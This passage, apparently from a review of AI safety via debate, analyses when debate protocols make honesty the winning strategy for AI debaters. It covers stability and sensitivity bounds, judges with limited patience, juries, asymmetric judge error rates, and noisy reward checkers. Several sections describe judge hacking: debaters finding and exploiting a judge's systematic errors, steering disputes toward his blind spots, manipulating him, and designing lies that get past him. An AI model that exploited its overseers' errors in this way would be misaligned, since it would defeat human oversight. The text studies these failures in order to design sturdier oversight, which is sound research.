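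The proof therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A low ρ means no small set of errors can overturn the step. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next, so that when Bob's lie is finally exposed, Alice gains more than she has lost so far.

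Let d be the number of levels in the argument. If Alice can answer all her own subclaims correctly and each step is ρ-stable, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob. If she answers some questions wrongly, some Bob can hold her to that amount times the fraction she answers correctly, plus a small error term. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice who is always right averages at least 1/256, while one who is right 90 percent of the time can be held to about 0.9/256.

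If no stable argument supports the truth, Alice can't win by telling it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Their first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

The theorem's result about Bob is also limited. Each extra subclaim in a step multiplies the bound on his work by about eight, so each step can have only a few subclaims. The proof that a good enough Bob exists relies on a procedure that nobody can carry out, because it needs the true answers along the way. The proof does not show whether training would find such a Bob, a question experimenters have begun to study.

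### Rejecting fragile arguments

The three researchers who found that error also published a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims, in which case she loses immediately, or pick one subclaim at random and continue the debate there.

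One of their examples is a claim that we would accept if most of the published papers on a subject were sound and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, support the claim. A majority is 50. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and finds a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 percent. For any number of papers, the calculation is

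$$\frac{2/3-1/2}{2/3}=\frac14$$

Bob doesn't have to know which papers are sound. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on them.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. One bad paper would overturn the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it only one time in fifty. Bob points out that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if all 50 are sound. Li and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that people's judgments are imprecise, so nobody should trust a conclusion that a single mistake could reverse.

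The same method works when the conclusion depends on the subclaims in some other way. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He uses the weights with the smallest sum, and that sum is the sensitivity, ρ, also called fractional block sensitivity. It is the same quantity as the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, each of the 66 has a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50 out of 99, each of the 50 has a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

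Bob has to pick a false subclaim at each of d levels, so he exposes a lie in a single debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Repeating the debate a number of times roughly proportional to ρᵈ makes detection almost certain. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in one debate, and the chance that he misses it in all 300 of 300 debates is less than 1 percent. By comparison, an argument that splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels has about 970,000 claims at the bottom.

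Li and colleagues also proved that a protocol that can only ask for human judgments and read the answers cannot do much better. To be right with probability 1 − ε, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ answers, including those Bob works out himself. In the three-level example, 90 percent reliability takes at least 52. If they look at far fewer, they will probably miss every answer in some set that could overturn the conclusion. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and both can see the whole argument, as long as every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different.

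Since the judge relies so heavily on random checks here, perhaps it doesn't need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, and that developers may be unable to guarantee either condition. They designed proofs in which a single untrusted system convinces the judge, provided that the conclusion would survive a small fraction of wrong answers. If the conclusion survives errors in 1 percent of the answers, the version that requires the least work has the judge check on the order of a hundred answers, however long the computation is. That version is secure only against a dishonest system with limited computing power.

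Nobody can do this for every computation, because the judge has to check every answer when the result depends on all of them. Li and colleagues add that Chen and colleagues need the entire computation to be fixed in advance, whereas Alice can decide how to break down her claim during the debate. The single-prover result still weakens the case for competition. When an argument is robust in this way, honesty's advantage may come more from the argument's structure than from having an opponent.

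### Comparing the guarantees

These results and Schwartzbach's theorem all favour honesty, but they rest on different ideas of equilibrium.

| Contest | Guarantee for honest play | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wagered dispute | The only subgame perfect equilibrium | The judge errs less than half the time |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The honest side can win against any opponent | Alice can write out the whole argument in steps people can check |
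| Prover-estimator debate | Alice is right on almost all questions in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium | She has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims |
| Sensitivity-based debate | A dominant strategy for both debaters | Alice has an argument with low sensitivity and can answer its subclaims |

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. In Li and colleagues' protocol, if Alice's claim is true and she has a suitable argument, she wins whatever Bob does. If her claim is false, Bob can expose her by following the rules, whatever she tries. Both results hold for each question separately.

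Honesty is not a dominant strategy in the wagered dispute. A buyer who knows that the seller gives in to every complaint does better by lying, because she keeps the lamp and gets her money back. Subgame perfection rules this out because it requires the seller to contest false complaints whenever he gains by doing so. The buyer's honesty therefore depends on what she expects him to do, which depends on how accurate they both think the judge is.

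In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as possible. In prover-estimator debate, Alice commits first, and Bob may need a different strategy for each of hers to keep her honest. The guarantee also holds only on average, so she may still answer a small share of questions wrongly. To approximate this equilibrium in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Li and colleagues expect a dominant strategy to be easier to train.

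### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of a debate the judge has to look at to reach the right verdict. For every question that debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

In the protocol behind the theorem, Alice writes out the judge's own calculation and Bob points to an error in it. If the calculation takes about a million elementary operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob disputes and three more to check it. No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the question, because if the judge read too few bits, some bits of the question could never affect his verdict. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes about the bits he reads.

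### The judge as an oracle

The other debate theorems also assume, less obviously, that the judge's answers are right. They model human judgment as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers any question in a single step. The correct answer to a larger question is then defined as whatever the full argument yields when the oracle answers every question in it. "True" therefore means "what people would conclude if they checked everything", and an honest debater predicts their judgments accurately.

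Random mistakes don't necessarily ruin this. Suppose the judge gets the last question wrong with probability γ, whichever side is right. In sensitivity-based debate, an honest Alice then loses a fraction γ of her debates, and a dishonest one loses more often by at least

$$\frac{1-2\gamma}{\rho^{d}}$$

This is the same 1 − 2γ as in the escrow contract, so honesty still does better if the judge is right more than half the time. But the difference can be very small. With γ = 0.1, ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice loses about 30 debates out of 300 and a dishonest one may lose only 34, so a single defeat no longer shows that she lied.

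Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, but the judge wrongly rejects 33 of those because they use an unfamiliar statistical method. If Alice reports all 66, Bob's random check has a 50% chance of finding a paper that the judge rejects. If she says that only 33 papers support the claim and that it is therefore false, she wins every debate, whatever Bob does. The rules then reward the wrong answer, even though every step of the proof still holds.

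Relatively few errors by the judge can hurt Alice. If the judge wrongly rejects 16 of the 66 papers, the remaining 50 are still a majority. But if Alice claims 66, a random check goes against her almost a quarter of the time, and if she claims 50, she loses because her argument is too sensitive.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The PSPACE theorem suggested to them that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits what debate can achieve, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their theorems could extend to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. The 2025 paper lists systematic human error among the problems that better protocols still have to solve.

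## The view that debaters will find and use the judge's errors

Schwartzbach's theorem treats the judge's error rate as a fixed number. In AI debate, the two sides largely decide what the judge sees and which question he finally has to answer, and training rewards them for whatever wins. Skilled debaters therefore have a reason to look for questions the judge gets wrong, so a judge who is nearly always right about ordinary questions may do much worse in a debate. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

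### A judge with limited patience

Even a judge who handles each piece of evidence correctly can reach the wrong verdict. In Kovařík and Carey's debate game, the outcome is the answer given by the debater who earns more reward. The debate error is the distance between that outcome and the true answer. A debate is truth-promoting if the error is zero in every Nash equilibrium, whatever the state of the world.

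To work out when this happens, Kovařík and Carey use a simplified version called feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, or features, and each argument reveals one of them. Lying about a feature doesn't pay, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge can check one feature per debate. The debaters can only choose which features to reveal. Each speaks N times, and then the judge's patience runs out. He starts with accurate probabilities for every feature, updates them on what he has heard, and ends with a belief f̂ between 0 and 1. If the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is

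$$u_1=|\hat f-a_2|-|\hat f-a_1|$$

so each debater wants the judge to end up closer to its own answer than to its opponent's.

Suppose Alice argues that a lottery ticket wins and Bob argues that it doesn't. Winning requires all four of the ticket's digits to match the draw, and they do. The judge knows that each digit had a 1 in 10 chance of matching.

- If each debater speaks four times, Alice reveals the four matching digits and the judge is certain that the ticket wins. Nothing Bob reveals can change this.
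- If each debater speaks three times, Alice reveals three matching digits while Bob talks about the colour of the ticket. The judge still gives the last digit a 1 in 10 chance of matching, so his belief ends at 0.1. The best answer for either debater is now 0.1, although the truth is 1.

Kovařík and Carey proved that N turns per debater are enough for any question that depends on at most N features, since either debater can reveal them all. With one more feature, the error can be as large as 1. For some questions, debate works badly in every state of the world. If the question is whether an odd number of coins landed heads, the judge's estimate stays at one half until he has seen every coin, and with one turn too few, neither debater can show him all the coins alone.

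Bob's tactic in the lottery example works only because the judge in the model takes the evidence at face value, ignoring that debaters select what they show him. If the fourth digit hadn't matched, Bob would have revealed it and won, so the judge should have inferred from his silence that it did match.

Extra turns may not help if Bob can make Alice waste them. He can point to an unlikely problem, such as a missing signature on the ticket, and Alice then has to use a turn to reveal that this lottery doesn't require a signature. If an objection takes three facts to answer, Alice needs three turns to respond to one of Bob's.

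A short debate also favours the side with a few strong arguments over the side with many weak ones. Suppose the odds start even, twenty independent facts each double the odds of the true answer, and three others each divide them by eight. Someone who knew all 23 facts would put the odds at 2,048 to 1 in favour of the true answer. If each side presents one fact per turn, the judge puts them at 64 to 1 against it after three turns each, and doesn't favour the true answer until each side has had ten turns.

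### The last word

The order of speaking doesn't matter in the lottery example, but in other feature debates the last speaker has an advantage because he knows everything the judge has heard and nobody can answer him.

A control panel has ten switches, and two debaters disagree about whether an odd number of them are on. The judge knows that each switch is off 999 times in 1,000, but today all ten are on. Whenever a debater reveals a switch that is on, the judge assumes that no others are and changes his mind, and each time he is about 99 percent sure. If each debater has three turns, the last speaker can win with either answer. He reveals another switch if the judge disagrees with him, and something irrelevant if the judge already agrees.

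The same could happen in debates conducted in words. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raises the possibility that every argument, sound or not, has a "pseudo-defeater", a reply that initially convinces the judge. Two skilled debaters could then keep reversing the verdict until time ran out.

Tossing a coin for who goes first makes the contest fair to the debaters, but it doesn't make the verdict more accurate. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a result that depends heavily on the order as a warning sign. The largest possible error is at least half the gap between the beliefs that the two orders produce, so such a debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth. But this test would miss the failure in the lottery example, where both orders lead to the same wrong answer.

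Human judges may favor whichever debater speaks first, since people tend to hold on to their first impression. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. The judges picked the real culprit 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent of the time when that debater spoke second.

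### Steering the dispute towards a mistake

Feature debate doesn't let a debater make a large claim and be held to it, which the rules in the previous section rely on. Under those rules, if Alice says that all four digits match, Bob has to name one that doesn't, and a single check settles the dispute. Kovařík and Carey thought such commitments were probably critical to debate's success. But when the judge answers fewer questions, each answer matters more, and the debaters choose which questions he answers.

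Take the rules under which Alice writes out every step and Bob disputes one of them. Suppose the judge is wrong about one step in 1,000, scattered at random but always the same ones, and Bob knows which they are. An honest argument of 1,000 steps contains at least one that the judge would wrongly reject with probability

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$$

A judge who errs on 0.1 percent of steps rules against an honest Alice 63 percent of the time, well above Schwartzbach's threshold of one half. A dishonest Alice can exploit the same judge by building an argument whose only false step is one he accepts.

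Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looked for a way to protect debate from such errors. He starts by assuming that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. (This ε is unrelated to the margin in the escrow contract.) That fraction depends on which questions are counted. Irving contrasts a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, with the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Debaters might concentrate on strange questions that people rarely meet in ordinary life and mostly get wrong.

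Suppose a judge believes that a positive result from a 99-percent-accurate test means a 99 percent chance of having the disease. If the disease affects one person in 1,000, the real chance is about 9 percent. Few everyday questions depend on this mistake, so it hardly affects the judge's error rate on the natural distribution. But a debater defending a false medical claim could try to steer every dispute toward a question that does. The opponent can explain the mistake, but that helps only if the judge understands the explanation.

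Developers can observe the induced distribution in the behaviour of trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. Irving points out that in both cases it is still an assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε. There is already evidence that training can exploit a judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found this when a language model was trained against its own judgments, although Kenton and colleagues found that a debate opponent reduces the problem.

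### Letting the challenger overwrite the judge

Irving's proposal lets Bob, who is arguing against Alice's claim, choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of questions.

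We can apply this to the earlier example of a claim that is true if at least 50 of 99 papers support it. Suppose the 99 papers are the only questions that count and ε is 10 percent, so Bob can overwrite nine answers.

- The claim is true and the judge accepts 66 papers. Bob can bring the number down to 57, and Alice still wins.
- The claim is false because only 49 papers support it, but the judge wrongly accepts another six. Under the ordinary rules, Alice could win with 55. Now Bob can bring the number down to 46, and she loses. He doesn't have to know which six the judge got wrong.
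- The claim is true and the judge correctly accepts 55 papers. Bob can again bring the number down to 46, so Alice loses even though she is right.

The rule protects against false claims because the judge's real errors are one of the sets that Bob can choose. If Alice's argument depends on those errors, Bob can restore the correct answers. But Alice also loses some true claims, because her argument may have to hold up under both the judge's mistakes and Bob's changes, which together can affect up to 2ε of the answers.

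In a realistic debate, the set would be far too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters have seen the question. The developers ask Cliff whether a question belongs to the set, and they restore the saved copy after each answer so he can't adapt to what happens in the debate. They also ask him about questions drawn at random from the distribution to check that he doesn't reject too many.

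Cliff would need to have thought about a vast number of possible questions before the debate began, which Irving admitted could be very hard. Debaters with limited computing power could also allow only for sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. Irving expected something useful to still hold in that case, but he wasn't confident.

### Wei Dai's objections

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied to Irving's post by asking how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify, but many of the questions we would want people to answer have no known correct answers to compare theirs with.

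Irving offered two approaches. Developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example by giving a team of experts plenty of time. If ordinary judges disagree with the experts on 3 percent of questions, that is a rough estimate of ε, provided the developers know which distribution to sample from. This misses any mistake that the experts also make.

The other approach is to raise ε until the system starts to fail at the work it is meant to do, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this wasn't a great option. It gives the most protection possible while the system can still do its work, but the judge's real error rate could be higher than ε.

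Dai also doubted that hard questions have arguments robust enough to win. He imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no real program can do in every case. Suppose the debate is about one program, T, and Alice can't prove the answer without the oracle. If Bob can change the oracle's answers for a fraction ε of all programs, he can change them for every program with any bearing on T, since those make up only a tiny part of that fraction. Alice then has no way to win.

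The same problem would arise with the 99 papers if ε were a fraction of all the questions people receive. One percent of a million questions is 10,000, more than enough for Bob to overwrite every answer about the papers.

Dai wasn't sure how relevant his analogy was, and it assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply dealt only with the choice of ε and didn't answer this objection. If Bob had to choose before seeing the question, he couldn't target T, but he would also have to guess which of the judge's errors Alice would use.

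Another option is to measure ε over the questions that come up in debates (the induced distribution). Bob could then overwrite only a small part of what the judge has to decide. But the judge would have to be right about nearly all of those questions, which is harder to believe because debaters have an incentive to steer towards the judge's mistakes. Using the natural distribution makes the assumption about people more believable, but it gives Bob too much power.

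Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, wanted a more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. The set of questions a judge gets wrong may therefore grow during the debate. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the evidence in each story stayed the same, but some versions gave one side's speeches extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing for the judge to hold on to. Taken together, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong.

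Kovařík and Carey also mention bribes and threats, which can work even if the debater can't carry them out, as long as the judge believes them. Irving's rule covers manipulation only if ε is large enough to include every answer that manipulation could change.

### Would a jury be harder to exploit?

If debaters look for one judge's blind spots, a jury whose members have different blind spots should be harder to exploit. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

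The usual case for juries comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, which Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei describe in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* The earlier figures for Kleros panels illustrate the theorem, and they hold only if jurors err independently. For K judges who each have an error rate of γ, *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies:

$$\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{K}\,[1+(K-1)r]$$

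Here r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If r is 0.2, a panel of 31 judges is equivalent by this measure to between four and five independent judges, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than five.

Debaters who choose the question can do more damage than the average correlation between jurors' errors suggests, because they only need to find questions that most of the jury gets wrong. Suppose each juror is wrong about a fixed 10 percent of questions, and these blind spots are independent of one another. A majority of five jurors is then wrong about 0.9 percent of questions, and a majority of 31 about seven in a billion. Under Irving's rule, developers could then use a much smaller ε, so more of Alice's true claims would survive. But if every juror has the same blind spot, the majority is still wrong about 10 percent of questions, however large the jury is. Voudouris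 and his co-authors warn that shared biases pose this danger, and a panel of copies of one AI model is an obvious candidate for it.

Seven questions in a billion may still be enough if debaters can find them and steer the dispute to them. Voudouris and his co-authors therefore consider it crucial to know a jury's worst-case performance over all the claims debaters could steer it towards. Carro and colleagues measured a jury's average accuracy on assigned topics, from which we can't infer its worst-case performance.

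The 2026 paper by Voudouris and his co-authors leaves several questions about jury design open, including how much weight to give a juror's confidence, how to make a jury diverse, whether to mix people with AI models, and whether jurors should talk before they vote. A juror who notices a trick could warn the others, but discussion can also make their errors less independent. In *SLMJury*'s tests of small language models on right-or-wrong questions, no discussion format did better than the group's strongest member alone, and a model that had started out right could switch to another model's confident wrong verdict.

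## What the judge has to get right

Schwartzbach's threshold of one half assumes that the judge errs equally often against honest buyers and honest sellers. Many judges favor one side. One who trusts couriers' receipts, for example, will rarely reject a true claim that a parcel arrived but will often accept a false one. We need two numbers to describe such a judge: a, the probability that he accepts a claim when it is true, and b, the probability that he accepts it when it is false. A judge with a single error rate γ is the special case a = 1 − γ and b = γ.

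The required values of a and b depend on the form of the contest. We derived the conditions below from the payoffs that Schwartzbach and the debate researchers describe, but the conditions themselves do not appear in those works. We assume, as Schwartzbach does in his proof, that the judge's error rates are fixed.

### Two rival answers

Suppose Alice and Bob each answer a question with either the truth or the same lie. They argue as well as they can, and the loser pays the winner an amount s. Kovařík and Carey observe that best play in the argument gives every pair of answers a fixed value, so the choice of answers is a simple matrix game. If both give the same answer, assume that each wins half the time. Alice's average payoffs are then:

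| | Bob tells the truth | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| Alice tells the truth | 0 | s(1 − 2γ) |
| Alice lies | −s(1 − 2γ) | 0 |

Honesty is an equilibrium exactly when γ is at most one half. Below one half, Alice and Bob each do better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. At exactly one half, every payoff is zero, so any pair of answers is an equilibrium. Above one half, each does better by lying.

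The stake s doesn't affect which choice is better, because doubling it doubles every number in the table. In the escrow contract, the stake matters because a seller can avoid the risk by forfeiting, but neither debater here can do that.

When several lies are possible, γ is the judge's error rate for the lie he is most likely to believe. A judge may also favour one of the speakers. Liu and colleagues' judges favoured the first speaker, and the honest side won 63 percent of the time when it spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. If debaters chose their own answers and tossed a coin for the order, these rates would give the truth a 52 percent chance of beating the lie, which is just enough to make honesty an equilibrium. If Alice always spoke first, she would win 63 percent of the time with the truth against a lie and 59 percent with a lie against the truth. Honesty would then be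 an equilibrium only if she won between 59 and 63 percent of the debates in which both told the truth. Below 59 percent she would gain by lying, and above 63 percent Bob would.

### One proposed answer

Bias in the judge matters much less when a proposer defends a single answer. Under Kenton and colleagues' vote-share reward, the proposer receives an average reward of *a* for a true answer and *b* for a false one, so it does better with a true answer whenever *a* exceeds *b*.

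The judge can reject most true answers and still meet the condition that a > b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, he rejects 70 percent of true answers, but a true answer is still three times as likely to win as a false one. Again, the size of the stake doesn't change whether honesty is better for the proposer. If the proposer gains w by winning and loses ℓ by losing, a true answer earns him (w + ℓ)(a − b) more on average than a false one, which is positive whenever a > b. This calculation doesn't cover the critic's incentive to be honest.

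The two forms of debate are closer than they look. Suppose the judge votes on each of two rival answers separately, picks the one he accepts, and tosses a coin if he accepts both or neither. The true answer then wins with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

This holds even if his two votes are correlated. The judge who accepts 30 percent of true answers and 10 percent of false ones would pick the true answer from a pair 60 percent of the time. His harshness cancels out because it affects both answers.

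But a and b describe finished answers, and a proposer often has to decide how to answer before it knows whether it will be right. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, the judge accepts honest mistakes at a rate b₀, and he accepts an answer designed to fool him at a rate b₁. Honest effort pays only if

$$pa+(1-p)b_0>b_1$$

If the proposer finds the true answer with probability p = 0.5, and the judge accepts true answers with probability a = 0.8, honest mistakes with probability b₀ = 0.3 and designed lies with probability b₁ = 0.6, then an honest attempt earns 0.55 on average and a designed lie earns 0.6. Lying earns more even though the judge accepts true answers more often than either kind of false one. The condition a > b is enough to make honesty the better strategy only when the proposer can find the true answer.

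### The escrow contract with a lopsided judge

In the escrow dispute, the judge decides whether to accept the seller's claim that he delivered the item. Let the seller's stake be λₛ and the buyer's λ_b, and keep the other rules the same. The contract should make a seller contest if he delivered and forfeit if he didn't:

$$xa-\lambda_s(1-a)>0>xb-\lambda_s(1-b)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{xb}{1-b}<\lambda_s<\frac{xa}{1-a}$$

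Such a stake exists exactly when a exceeds b. The buyer's stake has to deter her from complaining about an item she has received. She knows that the seller would contest and win with probability a, so her stake has to satisfy

$$y-x>y-(x+\lambda_b)a\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda_b>\frac{x(1-a)}{a}$$

If the contract sets the two stakes separately, a > b is enough. If both parties must stake the same amount, the buyer's lower limit must also be below the seller's upper limit, which requires a to be above one half.

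Here are the stakes for a lamp that costs 100 euros, with one judge who is hard on sellers and another who is easy on them:

| | a = 0.4, b = 0.1 | a = 0.8, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's stake | 11 to 67 | 150 to 400 |
| Buyer's stake | above 150 | above 25 |
| One common stake | impossible | 150 to 400 |

The judge in the first column rejects an honest seller's claim 60 percent of the time. Suppose the seller stakes 40 euros and the buyer 200. An honest seller who contests has a 40 percent chance of winning 100 euros and a 60 percent chance of losing 40, for an average gain of 16. A dishonest seller who contests would lose 26 on average, so he forfeits. A false complaint has a 40 percent chance of costing the buyer 300 euros, or 120 on average, while accepting the lamp costs her 100, so she accepts it. Both behave honestly, even though this judge would usually rule against an honest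 seller.

The judge in the second column believes most sellers, including most of the dishonest ones. A stake equal to the price, which Schwartzbach recommends for a symmetric judge, is too small here, because a seller who kept the lamp would gain 60 − 40 = 20 euros on average by contesting. With a stake of 200 euros, he would lose 20 euros on average.

With a lopsided judge, Schwartzbach's argument about arbitrary payments gives a weaker requirement than γ below one half. If a seller who contests gains ω by winning and loses ℓ by losing, then

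$$\omega a-\ell(1-a)>0>\omega b-\ell(1-b)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad(\omega+\ell)(a-b)>0$$

If winning is better than losing, this means a > b. For a symmetric judge, a > b and γ < ½ are equivalent, so the original proof gave no way to distinguish them.

### Why one half still matters

The buyer's stake has no upper limit in the table because an honest buyer expects the seller to forfeit. Suppose instead that he contests anyway, out of spite or because he has committed himself to it. A buyer who never received the lamp loses the price x for certain if she stays silent. If she complains, she loses x + λ_b with probability b. Complaining is better only if

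$$b<\frac{x}{x+\lambda_b}$$

With a stake equal to the price, the right-hand side is one half.

With a common stake of 200 euros, b has to be below one third, so the judge who accepts 60 percent of false claims fails this test. A complaint would cost the buyer 180 euros on average, while silence would cost her only 100. She therefore stays silent, and a seller who can make his threat credible keeps both the lamp and the money. Separate stakes solve this too. If the buyer stakes 40 euros and the seller 200, a complaint costs her 84 euros on average, which is less than silence, so she complains. In general, her stake has to lie between x(1 − a)/a and x(1 − b)/b, and such a stake exists whenever a > b.

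A common stake that withstands the threat needs more. It has to exceed xb/(1 − b) to deter the dishonest seller and stay below x(1 − b)/b to keep the honest buyer willing to complain, which is possible only if b is below one half. Adding the earlier requirement on a gives the last row of this table:

| Contest | Honesty is the better choice when |
|---|---|
| Two rival answers, zero-sum reward | The judge prefers the truth more than half the time |
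| One proposed answer | a > b |
| Escrow, separate stakes | a > b |
| Escrow, one common stake | a > b and a > ½ |
| Escrow, one common stake, seller may contest regardless | a > ½ and b < ½ |

One half also matters to a designer who doesn't know a and b precisely, because a common stake equal to the price always works if a is above one half and b is below it. Separate stakes need better estimates. With the judge who is hard on sellers, a seller's stake of 40 euros was enough because b was 0.1. If b were 0.3, a dishonest seller would gain 30 − 28 = 2 euros on average by contesting, and the contract would fail even though a still exceeds b.

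### Fourteen language models as judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured the two acceptance rates separately for 14 language models acting as judges. Each model wrote feedback explaining the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. The researchers compared these judgments with labels from human experts, which covered the feedback written by six of the models.

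Most of the judges recognized valid feedback more than 96 percent of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25 percent of the time, so a is about 0.96 and b is about 0.75. Because they still accept valid feedback more often, a proposer would earn 0.21 more on average with valid feedback than with invalid feedback if these rates stayed fixed. If the same judges voted separately on two rival answers, they would pick the valid one about 60 percent of the time.

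Such a judge would be a poor arbiter under the original escrow contract. With a price and stake of 100 euros, a seller who kept the lamp would gain 50 euros on average by contesting. If both parties put up the same stake, it would have to be above 300 euros to deter him, and an honest buyer could not then afford to challenge a seller who always contests. With separate stakes, the seller might put up 500 euros and the buyer 20.

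A judge who accepts fewer valid items can give a stronger incentive. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83.8 percent of valid feedback, the lowest share of any model, but it rejected 53.5 percent of invalid feedback, the highest share. Its a exceeds its b by 0.37. It was also right more than half the time on each kind of feedback.

Overall accuracy does not show this difference. Only about 7.5 percent of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge who accepted everything would be right 92.5 percent of the time. The typical judge, with a = 0.96 and b = 0.75, would be right about 91 percent of the time, yet only the typical judge gives a proposer any reason to be honest. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues used to track their judge, does show the difference because it is positive exactly when a exceeds b.

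Pooling the judges' votes helped only a little. A simple majority caught 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any item that at least four of the 14 judges rejected raised this to 30.9 percent, while the group still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid items. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so a designer without such labels could not have known to pick it.

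More than a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge. The models wrote them to help a student, and nobody had trained those models to deceive a judge. A proposer that learned to write only items of this kind would face a judge with b = 1, and no vote among these 14 models would reject its items.

A critic can widen the gap between a and b. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a format in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed. In three of their five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points while its rejection of correct answers stayed roughly flat, so b fell with little change in a. The other two pairings showed no benefit. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answers less often once it had a critic's opinion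 to summarize.

### Learning from a noisy judge

An equilibrium condition shows which answer earns more, but not that training will find it. Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a useful test of whether it will. Here, a program such as a set of software tests decides whether each attempt by a model earns a reward. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the program makes mistakes.

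Their condition for learning is that Youden's index, J, is positive. J is the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, or a − b, so this is the same condition as for a single proposed answer.

The training method explains why. The model writes a group of programs for the same problem, and the method makes those that score above the group's average more likely in future. Correct programs earn a on average and wrong ones earn b, so correct programs tend to be above average exactly when a > b. If p is the model's probability of writing a wrong program, its basic equation of motion is

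$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong programs die out if a exceeds b and take over if b exceeds a. If a and b are equal, the model drifts.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on its first try. After 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, it solved the following shares:

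| a | b | a − b | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The third row is the clearest evidence that a judge can reject most true answers and still teach honesty. The checker rejected 70 percent of correct programs, and the model still improved. In the last row, the checker was only slightly more likely to accept a wrong program than a correct one, and the model lost nearly all its ability.

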